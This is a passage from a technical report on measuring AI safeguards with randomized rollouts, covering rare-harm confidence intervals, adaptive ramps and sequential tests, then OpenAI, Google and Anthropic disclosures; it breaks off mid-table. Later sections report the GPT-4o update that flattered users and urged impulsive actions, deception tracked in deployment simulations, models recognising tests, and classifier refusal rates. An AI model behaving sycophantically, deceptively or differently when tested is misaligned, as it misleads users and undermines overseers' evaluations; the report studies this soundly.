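|---|---|
| Every account equally | +0.035 |
| In proportion to e_i(1 − e_i) | −0.70 |
| Only accounts with e_i of at least 0.05 | −1.00 |

The last answer is correct for high-risk accounts. Developers may be tempted to report it because the estimate, with a standard error of about 0.22 points, would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. The equally weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 points and would usually be statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer who drops the ordinary accounts should claim a benefit only for the high-risk ones.

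To recover the overall average from the cohort estimates, the analyst weights each one by its cohort's share of the units, as Freidling does. Weighting by precision instead gives the most influence to the cohorts with the least noisy estimates.

### Intervals that hold at any sample size

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the estimate following a bell curve, which can be far from true for rare harms even in a very large experiment. If 100 of the million accounts in the earlier example are harmful, 1% of all accounts are treated and the safeguard has no effect, there is a 37% chance that none of the harmful accounts is treated. The estimated effect is then −0.0101 percentage points, with an estimated standard error of only 0.0010. The interval excludes zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the safeguard eliminated all harm.

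The intervals from Freidling mentioned earlier avoid this failure. They rely on concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the simpler interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

τ̂_m ± B · √((1/N) ∑ 1/(e_i²(1 − e_i)²)) · √(log(2/α) / (2N))

In this formula, log is the natural logarithm, α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and B is the larger of |m| and |1 − m|. The midpoint gives the smallest B, ½, and so the shortest interval of this type. With a million accounts and 1% treated, the three factors are 0.5, 101 and 0.00136, and their product is 0.069. The interval therefore extends 6.9 percentage points on either side of the estimate, which is nearly 700 times the harm rate.

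The interval is so wide because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of values that each unit could contribute. It makes no use of the fact that almost every account is harmless. Freidling's second type of interval, based on a Bernstein inequality, also uses the observed variance. For yes-or-no outcomes with m = 0, it can take the form

τ̂ ± [√(2(1 + ε) V̂ log(2/α) / (N − 1)) + L log(2/α) / (N − 1)]

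V̂ is the sample variance of the units' contributions, ε is a correction of about 0.00001 for a million units, and L = 1/min(e_i) + 1/(1 − max(e_i)) is the length of a range that contains every possible contribution. This form applies Freidling's inequality with one common range for all units. The paper's general formula subtracts the midpoint of each unit's own range before calculating the variance, which makes the interval too wide for rare harms when cohorts have different assignment probabilities. If 90% of a million accounts had an assignment probability of 0.01 and the rest 0.5, the differences between the midpoints alone would widen the interval to about ±4 percentage points.

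Sandoval, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *On Nonasymptotic Confidence Intervals for Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, study small treatment probabilities, assuming that every unit has the same probability e. As e shrinks, the width of the Hoeffding interval grows like 1/√(Ne²), while theirs grows like 1/√(Ne), as the usual interval does. The improvement comes from an inequality that accounts for how unevenly units contribute to the estimate. When e is 0.01, for example, a treated unit has a weight of 100, but only about one unit in a hundred is treated. They also prove that no method can improve on this growth rate across all possible outcomes.

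The table compares interval half-widths (the distance from the estimate to either end) for a million accounts, with 1% treated and a harm rate of 0.010% in both arms. Freidling's improved version of the interval from Sandoval and colleagues uses tighter limits on each unit's contribution.

| Interval | Half-width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Freidling, Hoeffding, midpoint-centred | 6.9 |
| Sandoval and colleagues, original | 3.9 |
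| Sandoval and colleagues, improved by Freidling, m = 0 | 2.7 |
| Freidling, Bernstein, midpoint-centred | 1.4 |
| Freidling, Bernstein, m = 0 | 0.065 |
| Usual interval, m = 0 | 0.020 |

The interval from Sandoval and colleagues is better than the Hoeffding interval when the treated share is 1%, but even its improved version loses this advantage once the share passes about 8%. Neither interval's width depends on the observed outcomes, so neither gets narrower when the harm is rare. The Bernstein interval with m = 0 does, but its half-width is still more than six times the harm rate.

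Freidling calculates that the Bernstein interval is about 39% wider than the usual one in large samples. In the table it is more than three times as wide, because a million accounts are a small sample when the developer expects only one harmful treated account, and the last term of the formula still dominates. That term would shrink to a tenth of the first with about 180 harmful treated accounts. When none of the harmful accounts is treated, the usual interval fails, but the Bernstein interval is −0.010 plus or minus 0.040 points, which includes zero.

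Sandoval and colleagues also offer an interval that adapts to the observed variance. In a simulation with 10% of units treated and outcomes between 0 and 0.1, it was much tighter than their other intervals, but only at the lower limit, which is where the construction helps when outcomes are near zero. A developer can use that limit to bound how much harm a safeguard could have prevented, but not how much it might have caused.

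### How many accounts a rare harm requires

Suppose a developer hopes that a new safeguard will halve the harm rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 accounts, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. If p_0 is the harm rate without the safeguard, p_1 is the rate with it and every account has assignment probability e, the normal approximation gives

N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_1/e + p_0/(1 − e)] / (p_0 − p_1)²

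| Share treated | Accounts needed, in millions | Harmful treated accounts expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0 | 8 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 9 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 13 |
| 50% | 0.94 | 24 |

Raising the treated share from 25% to 50% only slightly reduces the number of accounts needed, but treating 1% requires 17 times as many as an even split. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. With half the accounts treated, detecting a fall from 10 to 9 per 100,000 would require about 30 million accounts. Changes in more common harms need far fewer, and detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% would take about 9,300.

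The figure for the 1% ramp is too optimistic for a randomization test. Under the sharp null, an average of about 16 harmful accounts would be treated, with a standard deviation of 4. The actual number averages 8, two standard deviations lower and close to the cutoff for rejection. The power is therefore between about 45% and 60%, depending on how the analyst defines a two-sided p-value. Reaching 80% power requires roughly 26 million accounts.

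When assignment probabilities differ, the required traffic depends mostly on the treatment probabilities of the accounts that cause harm. Suppose half of all harm comes from a cohort with a 50% chance of treatment and half from a cohort with a 1% chance, and the safeguard halves the rate of harm in both. By the same approximation, the developer needs about 8.5 million accounts. The second cohort produces 94% of the variance, so adding treated accounts there would help far more than adding them to the first.

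### Showing that a new safeguard is no worse

With so little power, failing to reject the null is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose 1% of a million accounts are treated, and the new safeguard doubles the harm rate from 10 to 20 per 100,000. The expected number of harmful treated accounts rises from one to two. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects only if there are at least four, which happens about 14% of the time. A developer who took "no significant difference" to mean "equally safe" would therefore miss the doubling in about six experiments out of seven.

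A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new safeguard. It suits changes that loosen a safeguard, such as Anthropic's rewrite of its Fable 5 biology classifier. The test has three steps:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin δ, the largest increase in the harm rate that would be acceptable.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the new safeguard raises the average harm rate by δ or more.
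3. Calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for the effect, and reject the null only if the limit is below δ.

With too little data, the upper limit is high, so the developer cannot conclude that the safeguard is acceptable. Freidling and Sandoval and colleagues both derive their intervals from one-sided bounds that can serve as the upper limit. Li and Ding describe a search over tables of potential outcomes that gives exact one-sided limits for a single cohort with a fixed treated count.

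Suppose the existing harm rate is 10 per 100,000, the margin is 5 per 100,000 and the new safeguard is exactly as safe as the old one. The table shows roughly how many accounts the developer needs for an 80% chance of proving non-inferiority.

| Method | 50% treated | 1% treated |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.0 million | 25 million |
| Test of the risk multiplier, r ≥ 1.5 | 1.5 million | 33 million |
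| Freidling's Bernstein bound, m = 0 | 2.2 million | 55 million |

The multiplier test expresses the margin as a ratio, so an increase from 10 to 15 is a factor of 1.5. It assumes the factor is the same for every account. Freidling's bound does not need this assumption and holds at any sample size, but it requires about twice as much traffic as the normal approximation.

A developer can usually detect the benefit of a looser safeguard long before ruling out an increase in harm. If loosening the safeguard lowers the share of accounts with a wrongly refused request from 5% to 4%, detecting the improvement takes about 13,500 accounts when half are treated and about 305,000 when 1% are. A developer who extends the rollout as soon as the benefit is clear and no increase in harm is visible will have almost no evidence about harm.

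Monitoring that misses harm shrinks the measured difference between the arms, which makes non-inferiority easier to prove and an ordinary difference harder to detect. Suppose the monitoring catches only half of the harmful accounts in each arm, and the new safeguard raises the true rate from 10 to 18 per 100,000. The measured rates will be 5 and 9. That increase of 4 is within the margin of 5, although the true increase of 8 is outside it. The developer therefore has to estimate how much harm the monitoring misses and reduce the margin accordingly.

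## Experience from online platforms: ramps that change over time

Large web companies have run staged releases for years. Each unit in the experiments described so far has one fixed assignment probability, but in a staged release a company may raise the treated share from 1% to 50% within days, keep early users in the treated arm throughout, fix the product along the way and check the results every hour. All of these practices affect how an analyst should redraw the assignments.

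### Ramps at LinkedIn and Uber

Mao and Bojinov (2021) report in *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* that LinkedIn limits its ramps to five treated shares: 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The steps below 50% are a risk-limiting phase in which teams look for bugs and bad side effects while few members are exposed. The 50% step is for measurement, because an even split gives the most power to detect a difference. Most experiments finish both phases within a week.

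Uber's system automates more of the process. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example in which 1% of users receive the new feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%. An algorithm continuously compares the arms and alerts the developers if an important metric differs significantly between them.

The framework keeps the two arms the same size. When 1% of users get the new feature, another 1% serve as controls and the analysis ignores the remaining 98%. Every analysed user therefore has an assignment probability of one half at every stage, which avoids the pooling problem described earlier. However, at a 1% ramp, discarding the other controls roughly doubles the variance of the estimated difference.

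Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next stage. A time-based ramp follows a timetable unless there is an alert. A power-based ramp treats as many users as it needs to detect a decline of a preset size. A risk-based ramp treats as many as it can while satisfying

P(N_T · δ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R

Here N_T is the total number of treated users, δ is the effect per user, C is the largest tolerable loss and R is the accepted risk of exceeding C. With R = 10%, the algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of δ, 1.28 standard deviations worse than the central estimate, and divides C by the corresponding loss per user to get the largest allowed N_T. If the pessimistic estimate is one lost order per 100 users and C is 1,000 orders, the algorithm allows up to 100,000 treated users in total.

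The team tested these rules on a week of real data, adding an artificial difference of about 5% to the treated arm in half of the tests.

| Ramp | Hours to detect the difference | Hours to full release if there is none | Runs that exceeded the tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

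All four ramps raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of runs and detected the difference in at least 97%. The risk-based ramp was the fastest and came close to its 10% target for excessive losses. Each figure comes from only 200 runs, so the gap between 12% and 14% could easily be due to chance. The metric also measured a common outcome, with an average of 0.7. Testing a safeguard against a harm that affects one account in 10,000 would produce far less information per hour.

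### Sizing each stage from a harm budget

Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose a budget that covers the whole release. The cost of a stage is the sum of Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) over its treated units, with negative values meaning damage. The developer chooses a budget B, which is a negative number, and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then keep the total cost R_T above B with high probability:

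P(R_T > B) ≥ 1 − δ

Each stage t gets its own tolerance Δ_t, and the product of the terms 1 − Δ_t must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the overall tolerance. With ten stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, dividing the risk equally gives each stage about 0.5%. Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimates of the two arms' averages, works out how much of the budget is probably left, and picks the largest treated group, up to half of the stage's units, that keeps the risk within Δ_t. If no group is small enough, it treats no units.

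The guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent and normally distributed, that treating one user does not affect another's outcome, and that each stage brings a new set of users. Li and colleagues argue that the method also works approximately for other outcomes if the effect is stable or improving. They ran 5,000 simulations of a release with ten stages of 500 users. With a tolerance of 5%, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, and about as often with yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with extreme values. When the effect worsened steadily, the method failed to control the risk because it relied on earlier stages to predict later ones.

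Li and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen their schedule without a stated budget, and that schedule roughly matched the one the algorithm recommended when it saved part of the budget for later. The match is weak support for the algorithm because Li and colleagues had only group-level statistics and simulated the individual users.

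The basic version would work poorly for rare harms. If no treated account has caused harm yet, the treated outcomes are all zero and so is their estimated variance. The formulas then assign no risk to the new safeguard, and the next stage can jump to 50%. A developer would need a cautious prior estimate of the harm rate, or Li and colleagues' extension for outcomes that do not follow a bell curve.

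### When the schedule is fixed in advance

Suppose a developer decides beforehand to treat 1% of new accounts in the first week, 5% in the second and 25% in the third. Each account is assigned once, when it arrives. The probabilities differ between weeks, but the draws are still independent, so Branson and Bind's test applies with each week's accounts as a cohort. If high-risk accounts have their own schedule, each combination of week and risk level is a cohort, and the analyst can shuffle the treatment labels within it.

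This applies to fewer ramps than it seems to. Uber's time-based ramp follows a timetable, but an alert can pause or reverse it, so later assignments still depend on earlier results. A delay caused by a server shortage is harmless if the shortage had nothing to do with which accounts were treated.

### When earlier results set later probabilities

Under the algorithm of Li and colleagues, the assignment probability in each stage depends on the harm in earlier stages. The log records the probabilities the developer used, but a different draw in the first stage could have changed the probability in the second. An analyst who treats the logged probabilities as fixed will redraw assignments from the wrong distribution.

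Suppose a developer tests a safeguard in a two-stage release, and the safeguard has no effect. Only one account in the first stage is harmful, and five are harmful in the second. The developer treats half of the first-stage accounts. If the harmful account is treated, the developer becomes cautious and treats 10% of the new accounts in the second stage. If it is a control, the safeguard looks promising and the developer treats 90%.

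In the real run, the harmful account in the first stage and two of the five in the second were treated. The logged probabilities are 0.5 for one harmful account and 0.1 for the other five, so the expected number treated is 1. The actual number is 3, so the centred count S is 2. The table shows the probability of a value at least this far from zero.

| First harmful account | Second-stage probability in the log | Chance that S is 2 or more from zero | Second-stage probability under the rule | Chance that S is 2 or more from zero |
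|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Control | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Average (the p-value) | | 0.045 | | 0.081 |

The analyst who trusts the log gets a p-value of 0.045 and rejects the null. But if the first harmful account had been a control, the second stage would have treated 90% of accounts, and a surprising value of S would have been just as likely as on the real path. The correct p-value is 0.081. Over many repetitions, the analyst would reject this true null 8.1% of the time, although the test is supposed to do so at most 5% of the time.

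The logged probability is evidence about earlier outcomes. For example, a second-stage probability of 0.1 means that the first harmful account was treated. *Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests* (2026) discusses a test for clinical trials that uses the allocation probabilities as its test statistic. If one treatment is better, an adaptive rule moves its probability towards 1.

### Re-running the allocation rule

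The repair is to redraw the whole process, including the decisions about later stages. Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, developed this approach for clinical trials:

1. Keep the units' outcomes, characteristics and order of arrival as they were.
2. Toss new coins for the first stage.
3. Apply the allocation rule to the new arms and the old outcomes, which gives new probabilities for the second stage.
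4. Toss coins with those probabilities, and continue in this way to the end.
5. Calculate the statistic, including its new expected value if it is centred.

After many repetitions, the +1 formula gives the p-value. The product formula still gives the probability of each list w, except that e_i is now the probability the rule would have set for unit i after the earlier assignments in that list. The analyst can calculate this probability because the sharp null fixes the outcomes, so the earlier proof of validity applies.

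The test requires a ramp rule that a computer can repeat. If a manager looked at a dashboard and chose 10% by judgment, nobody can know what the manager would have chosen after a different random assignment. A developer who wants to use the test should therefore write the rule as code before the release and follow it.

The method also requires that future users not respond to the assignments. Simon and Simon show that it protects against time trends unrelated to the assignments, but not strictly against cases where later patients' prognosis depends on knowledge of the current probabilities. Something similar could happen if a developer announced that a looser safeguard was doing well and would go to half of all accounts, and the news attracted attackers.

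The test can also lose power. If a rule gives every new account the version with the better record so far, assignment involves no randomness, so every redraw reproduces the real assignment and the p-value is 1. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, address this by also rearranging the order of the units and weighting each rearrangement by its probability under the allocation rule. In their simulations, this method can detect effects even when the rule is deterministic. But rearranging the order requires outcomes to behave the same way throughout the experiment, which is doubtful when attackers are learning how to get past a safeguard.

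### When results decide whom to include

Adaptive releases can also change which accounts take part. A developer might notice that a safeguard seems to help high-risk accounts, extend it only to them, and then test whether it works for that group. *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Freidling, Zhao and Gao, 2024) studies the same situation in a medical trial where patients with high genetic risk respond better in the first stage, so the trial then recruits only high-risk patients.

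The naive test is unfair here because it compares the real first-stage assignment, which led to the choice of this group, with many redraws that would not have. The simplest remedy is to test only the second stage, which is valid but discards the first-stage data. Freidling and colleagues instead run a conditional randomization test on both stages, using only redraws that would have led the developer to the same decision. In the two-stage example above, the developer decided to treat 10%, so the first harmful account must be treated in every redraw, and the p-value is again 0.081.

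The method requires a record of exactly what information influenced the decision. If the decision depended only on which of three categories the first result fell into, many redraws will match that category. If the developers studied the data in detail before deciding, few or no redraws will match what they saw, and the test will effectively use only the second stage.

A platform usually records outcomes even for accounts outside the experiment, whereas a clinical trial has no data on patients it never recruited. Under a sharp null that covers all accounts, those outcomes would have been the same if the accounts had been in the experiment. If all accounts were monitored equally thoroughly, the analyst can therefore re-run a rule that would have included different accounts, or simulate continuing a ramp that stopped early.

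### What clinical trials have learned

Medical statisticians have long argued about these designs. In response-adaptive randomization, each patient's chance of getting a treatment depends on how earlier patients fared. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory back to the 1930s and notes that researchers still disagree about how useful it is. The method appeals because more patients get the better treatment, which is similar to the reason for cutting back a safeguard that appears to cause harm.

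When assignment probabilities respond to earlier results, a standard test can reject too many true nulls even after a correction for multiple comparisons, as *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* (Robertson and Wason, 2019) shows. *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2024) shows that Fisher's exact test can also reject too many true nulls under one such design. Fisher's test is exactly valid for a cohort with a single fixed probability, but a developer can't keep using it once the probability responds to results. Published trials are not always a good guide to handling this, since trial reports may give little detail on how the analysis accounts for the adaptive allocation, according to the systematic review *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (2026).

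Baas and colleagues also explain that re-running the rule may have low power because the randomization test holds the whole sequence of outcomes fixed, and sometimes only a few allocation histories are compatible with it. They offer exact tests that hold less fixed and can be computed on a standard computer for trials of up to 960 participants. But their tests assume that each treatment has a constant success rate, while randomization tests remain valid when rates drift over time. For a safeguard under attack, that robustness probably matters more than the extra power.

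Under unequal allocation, even a rule that ignores outcomes can move the centre of the reference distribution away from zero, as in the trials that Kaiser studied. *Sequence balance minimisation* (Madurasinghe, 2017) describes an example by Proschan and colleagues in which two of every three patients get the treatment. The method chose each assignment to keep the arms balanced. Of the three possible orders, treatment–control–treatment occurred with probability 2/3 and control–treatment–treatment with probability 1/3, so the third patient always got the treatment.

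If the three outcomes are y_1, y_2 and y_3, the difference between the arms then averages (y_3 − y_2)/2 under the sharp null, which is generally not zero. Madurasinghe's alternative allows all three orders, and its reference distribution was centred on zero in simulations with 1,000 trials per scenario. A developer who balances the arms by a similar rule should check that no position in the sequence always gets the same arm.

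### Accounts that stay in the experiment

At each new stage, LinkedIn keeps treated members in treatment and adds more from the control group. Mao and Bojinov describe this as a "no going back" constraint, and most technology companies follow it to give users a consistent experience. When the treated share rises from 1% to 5%, a member who was a control is therefore treated with probability 0.04/0.99, or about 4.04%.

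An analyst who redraws each stage separately would treat one random decision as several. Suppose 100 accounts each cause harm in two successive stages, and each account is assigned once, with a 50% chance of being in the treated arm for both stages. The number of harmful treated cases, counting an account once per stage, has a standard deviation of 10. Redrawing the stages separately would give a standard deviation of only 7.1, so a 5% test would reject a true null about 17% of the time.

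The solution is to redraw each account's whole path. In each redraw, the computer gives every account one random number between 0 and 1, and the account starts treatment at the first stage whose treated share exceeds that number. This reproduces the ramp, and no account returns to control. If the shares depend on results, the computer recalculates them within each redraw, but each account keeps its number for that redraw.

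Persistent accounts also complicate estimates of the effect. An account in its third week with a new safeguard may behave differently from one in its first week, perhaps because the user has learned what the safeguard blocks. Mao and Bojinov have to assume no such carryover for one of their designs. They suggest making this more plausible by adding a cool-down period in which no account has the new safeguard, but withholding a safeguard against serious harm from everyone would often be unacceptable.

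### Changing the safeguard between stages

Teams often fix a product after the first stage. At LinkedIn, a new bidding system for advertisers improved the main metrics but made campaigns with small audiences spend less of their budgets. The team traced the problem to a parameter that was the same for all campaigns, made it adaptive, and confirmed the fix in later stages.

LinkedIn allows such changes without restarting the ramp if they are minor and add no risk. In Mao and Bojinov's analysis, all changes must come before the final 50% stage, so that at least one 50% stage tests the finished version. A developer could adopt a similar rule for a classifier, although even a small change to its threshold might count as adding risk.

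If the analyst pools the stages, the sharp null is that no version had any effect on anyone. Rejecting it does not show that the final version works, because an earlier one may be responsible. To test only the final version, the analyst can drop the accounts that were already treated and compare the rest. If the ramp went from 10% to 50%, each account that was a control at 10% had a probability of 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of getting the new version. Because these assignments are newly randomized, the comparison is valid even if the first stage's results prompted the change.

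Mao and Bojinov measured how much LinkedIn gained from repairing features between their early and final versions. They compared the first stage of 1,065 experiments with the last 50% stage, subtracting any change over time among members who were controls in both. The improvements amounted to 20.3% of the year-on-year growth in a measure of user engagement. This suggests that early versions can differ materially from final ones, although the p-value of 0.068 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Features that started at 1% tended to improve more than those that started at 25%.

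### Looking at the results repeatedly

A ramp requires someone to check the results before every increase. An ordinary 5% test repeated at five equally spaced points has about a 14% chance of rejecting a true null at least once. Uber's system checks every hour, or 168 times a week.

A developer who plans only a few checks can use a stricter threshold for each, such as 1% at each of five checks. Clinical trials sometimes use much lower thresholds for early checks, and Zhang, Zhao and Luo (2023) point out in *Number of Repetitions in Re-randomization Tests* that a randomization test may then need an impractically large number of redraws. With the +1 formula, a p-value as low as 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 redraws. Zhang, Zhao and Luo propose an adaptive procedure that reduces the number.

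For continuous monitoring, Zhao and colleagues use a sequential test, which remains valid however often the analyst looks. Theirs is a mixture sequential probability ratio test, and it gives the interval

difference ± √( V(V + τ)/τ · [2 log(1/α) + log((V + τ)/V)] )

V is the estimated variance of the difference between the arms, and τ, chosen in advance, reflects how large an effect the developer expects. For any τ, the 95% interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for a single look. Reaching 80% power takes about 60% more users than with a single look, according to a sample-size formula that Zhao and colleagues fitted to simulations.

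The test assumes independent observations, but Uber records sessions, and one person can have many. When Zhao and colleagues ignored this, the false alarm rate rose above 5%. They corrected for this by splitting users into ten groups at random, recalculating the average with each group left out, and estimating V from how much the averages varied.

This interval relies on averages following a bell curve, which makes it unsuitable for very rare harms. A running score based on the known assignment probabilities avoids the problem, and Grünwald and colleagues study tests of this general kind. The developer first chooses a risk multiplier r to look for, such as 2 for a safeguard that doubles the risk. The score starts at 1. Each time the monitoring finds a new harmful account i, the developer multiplies the score by

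r / (1 − e_i + r·e_i) if the account is treated, or 1 / (1 − e_i + r·e_i) if it is a control

Under the sharp null, this factor has an expected value of 1. A positive score with that property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer can check after every harmful account and raise the alarm at 20. The probabilities may depend on harms already counted in the score, as in an adaptive ramp, because the calculation needs only the value of e_i that applied when the account was assigned. An account's arm must not influence the ramp until the score has counted that account.

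At a 1% ramp with r = 2, each harmful treated account multiplies the score by 1.98 and each harmful control by 0.99. If five of the first 47 harmful accounts are treated, the score reaches 20 and triggers the alarm. Showing a benefit takes much longer. With r = 0.5, each harmful control multiplies the score by only 1.005, so reaching 20 would take 598 harmful controls and no harmful treated accounts.

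## Reports from deployed AI systems: live tests and replayed conversations

AI developers also run randomized tests on live traffic, but they publish much less about them than LinkedIn and Uber do about theirs. The fullest account describes an update that looked favourable in a small live test, but that the developer withdrew within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

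Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. Users had then seemed to like it in a small A/B test, a kind of test OpenAI judges by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of checks, and no evaluation tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and said that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

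Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report another warning: in March, OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New York Times* investigation, the new version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. A live test compares a candidate with the existing version, so it could have shown at most that sycophancy had risen. A developer would still have had to judge whether the old level was acceptable.

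The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly, but higher approval, however small its p-value, was no evidence about sycophancy. Randomization makes the arms comparable on every outcome, including unrecorded ones, but it supports conclusions only about the outcomes measured. Sycophancy probably helped to raise approval. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, so the test evaluated the model partly on a signal it had been trained to raise.

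OpenAI could have used the same random assignment to compare sycophancy, by having graders score a sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm each answer came from. A developer that keeps the transcripts and assignment records can do this after a test has ended, as long as it does not try many outcomes and report only one.

OpenAI promised to block future launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Satisfaction still measures approval, so it could miss harm to people who remain happy with a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

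### Live tests that measured harm

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports early A/B tests in which the company graded a random sample of answers for sycophancy. The faster of the new models, gpt-5-main, was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paid users. The sycophancy score on a fixed test set fell similarly, by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. Reporting free and paid users separately helps, because a pooled figure could mislead if the two groups had different assignment probabilities. But the card doesn't give margins of error for the A/B percentages or the number of users in each arm, so readers can't test the differences.

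OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers rarer harms, again using test sets and A/B tests. The table compares each new model with its immediate predecessor.

| Undesired answers about | New model | On test sets | In live A/B tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | slightly worse | slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health | Thinking | better | slightly better, low confidence |
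| Emotional reliance | Instant | slightly worse | worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | slightly worse | better, high confidence |

The live results for self-harm were neutral for the Instant model and better for the Thinking model, both with low confidence. OpenAI warns that the error bars are wide because the harms are very rare and the tests were small, and it does not define "high confidence". Six independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so one clear result out of six is weaker evidence than the same result from a single comparison.

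In two of the four rows, the test sets and the live tests show changes in different directions. The test sets consist of difficult, typically very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models, so a model could do worse on them and better on ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a similar conflict over self-harm, where the test sets showed a regression but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI said it would investigate. Until it does, the test sets deserve some weight, because a live test that finds no increase in a rare harm may be too small to detect one.

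Google's test of a watermark for AI-written text is the largest of the disclosed live tests and has the clearest design. The watermark is a hidden pattern in word choices that software can detect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* reports that Google sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini model and an equal number to the ordinary version. Across about 20 million responses, thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison needs no weights because the two groups were the same size. Ratings are a sensible outcome because Google wanted to know whether the watermark made answers worse, but they don't show whether it reduces the harm done with AI-written text.

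No AI developer appears to have published a randomization test of a safeguard that uses each unit's own assignment probability. The evidence for using these methods on AI safeguards therefore comes from proofs, simulations and other fields. Developers may run such tests privately. They could also let outsiders run them with little effort because, for example, Fisher's exact test on a cohort with one fixed probability requires only the number of units and the number of harmful units in each arm.

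### Refusal rates on production traffic

Developers have published refusal rates for real traffic, but their comparisons did not use random assignment. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to extract dangerous information such as how to make chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the company's Claude.ai service. This increase amounts to 19 conversations, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points from sampling error alone.

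Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in a "shadow deployment", in which a classifier scores live traffic but its results do not affect the answers. It flagged 0.05% of queries over December 2025. They contrast this with the earlier 0.38%, a nearly eightfold improvement. In their table, however, the older type of system refused 0.073% of production queries, and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the final one. The systems also guarded different Claude models, so even these differences may have other causes. None of the figures is a rate of wrongful refusal, because some of the flagged queries were presumably real attempts at misuse.

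A developer could compare the old and new classifiers much more cleanly by running both in shadow mode on the same queries. Any difference in flags would then be due to the classifiers.

### Replaying old conversations

A developer can compare whole models in the same way by replaying past conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the details. It works as follows:

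1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then use an automatic grader to count the known kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

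Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT‑5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content and 9 others, mostly forms of deception. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow the company to train on their data. The sample also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

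Models can often recognise most test sets as tests, and may answer differently for that reason. Replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use. OpenAI asked GPT‑5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT‑5.4 Thinking before its release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table gives some of the final figures, per 100,000 answers.

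| Behaviour | GPT‑5.2, actual | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, actual |
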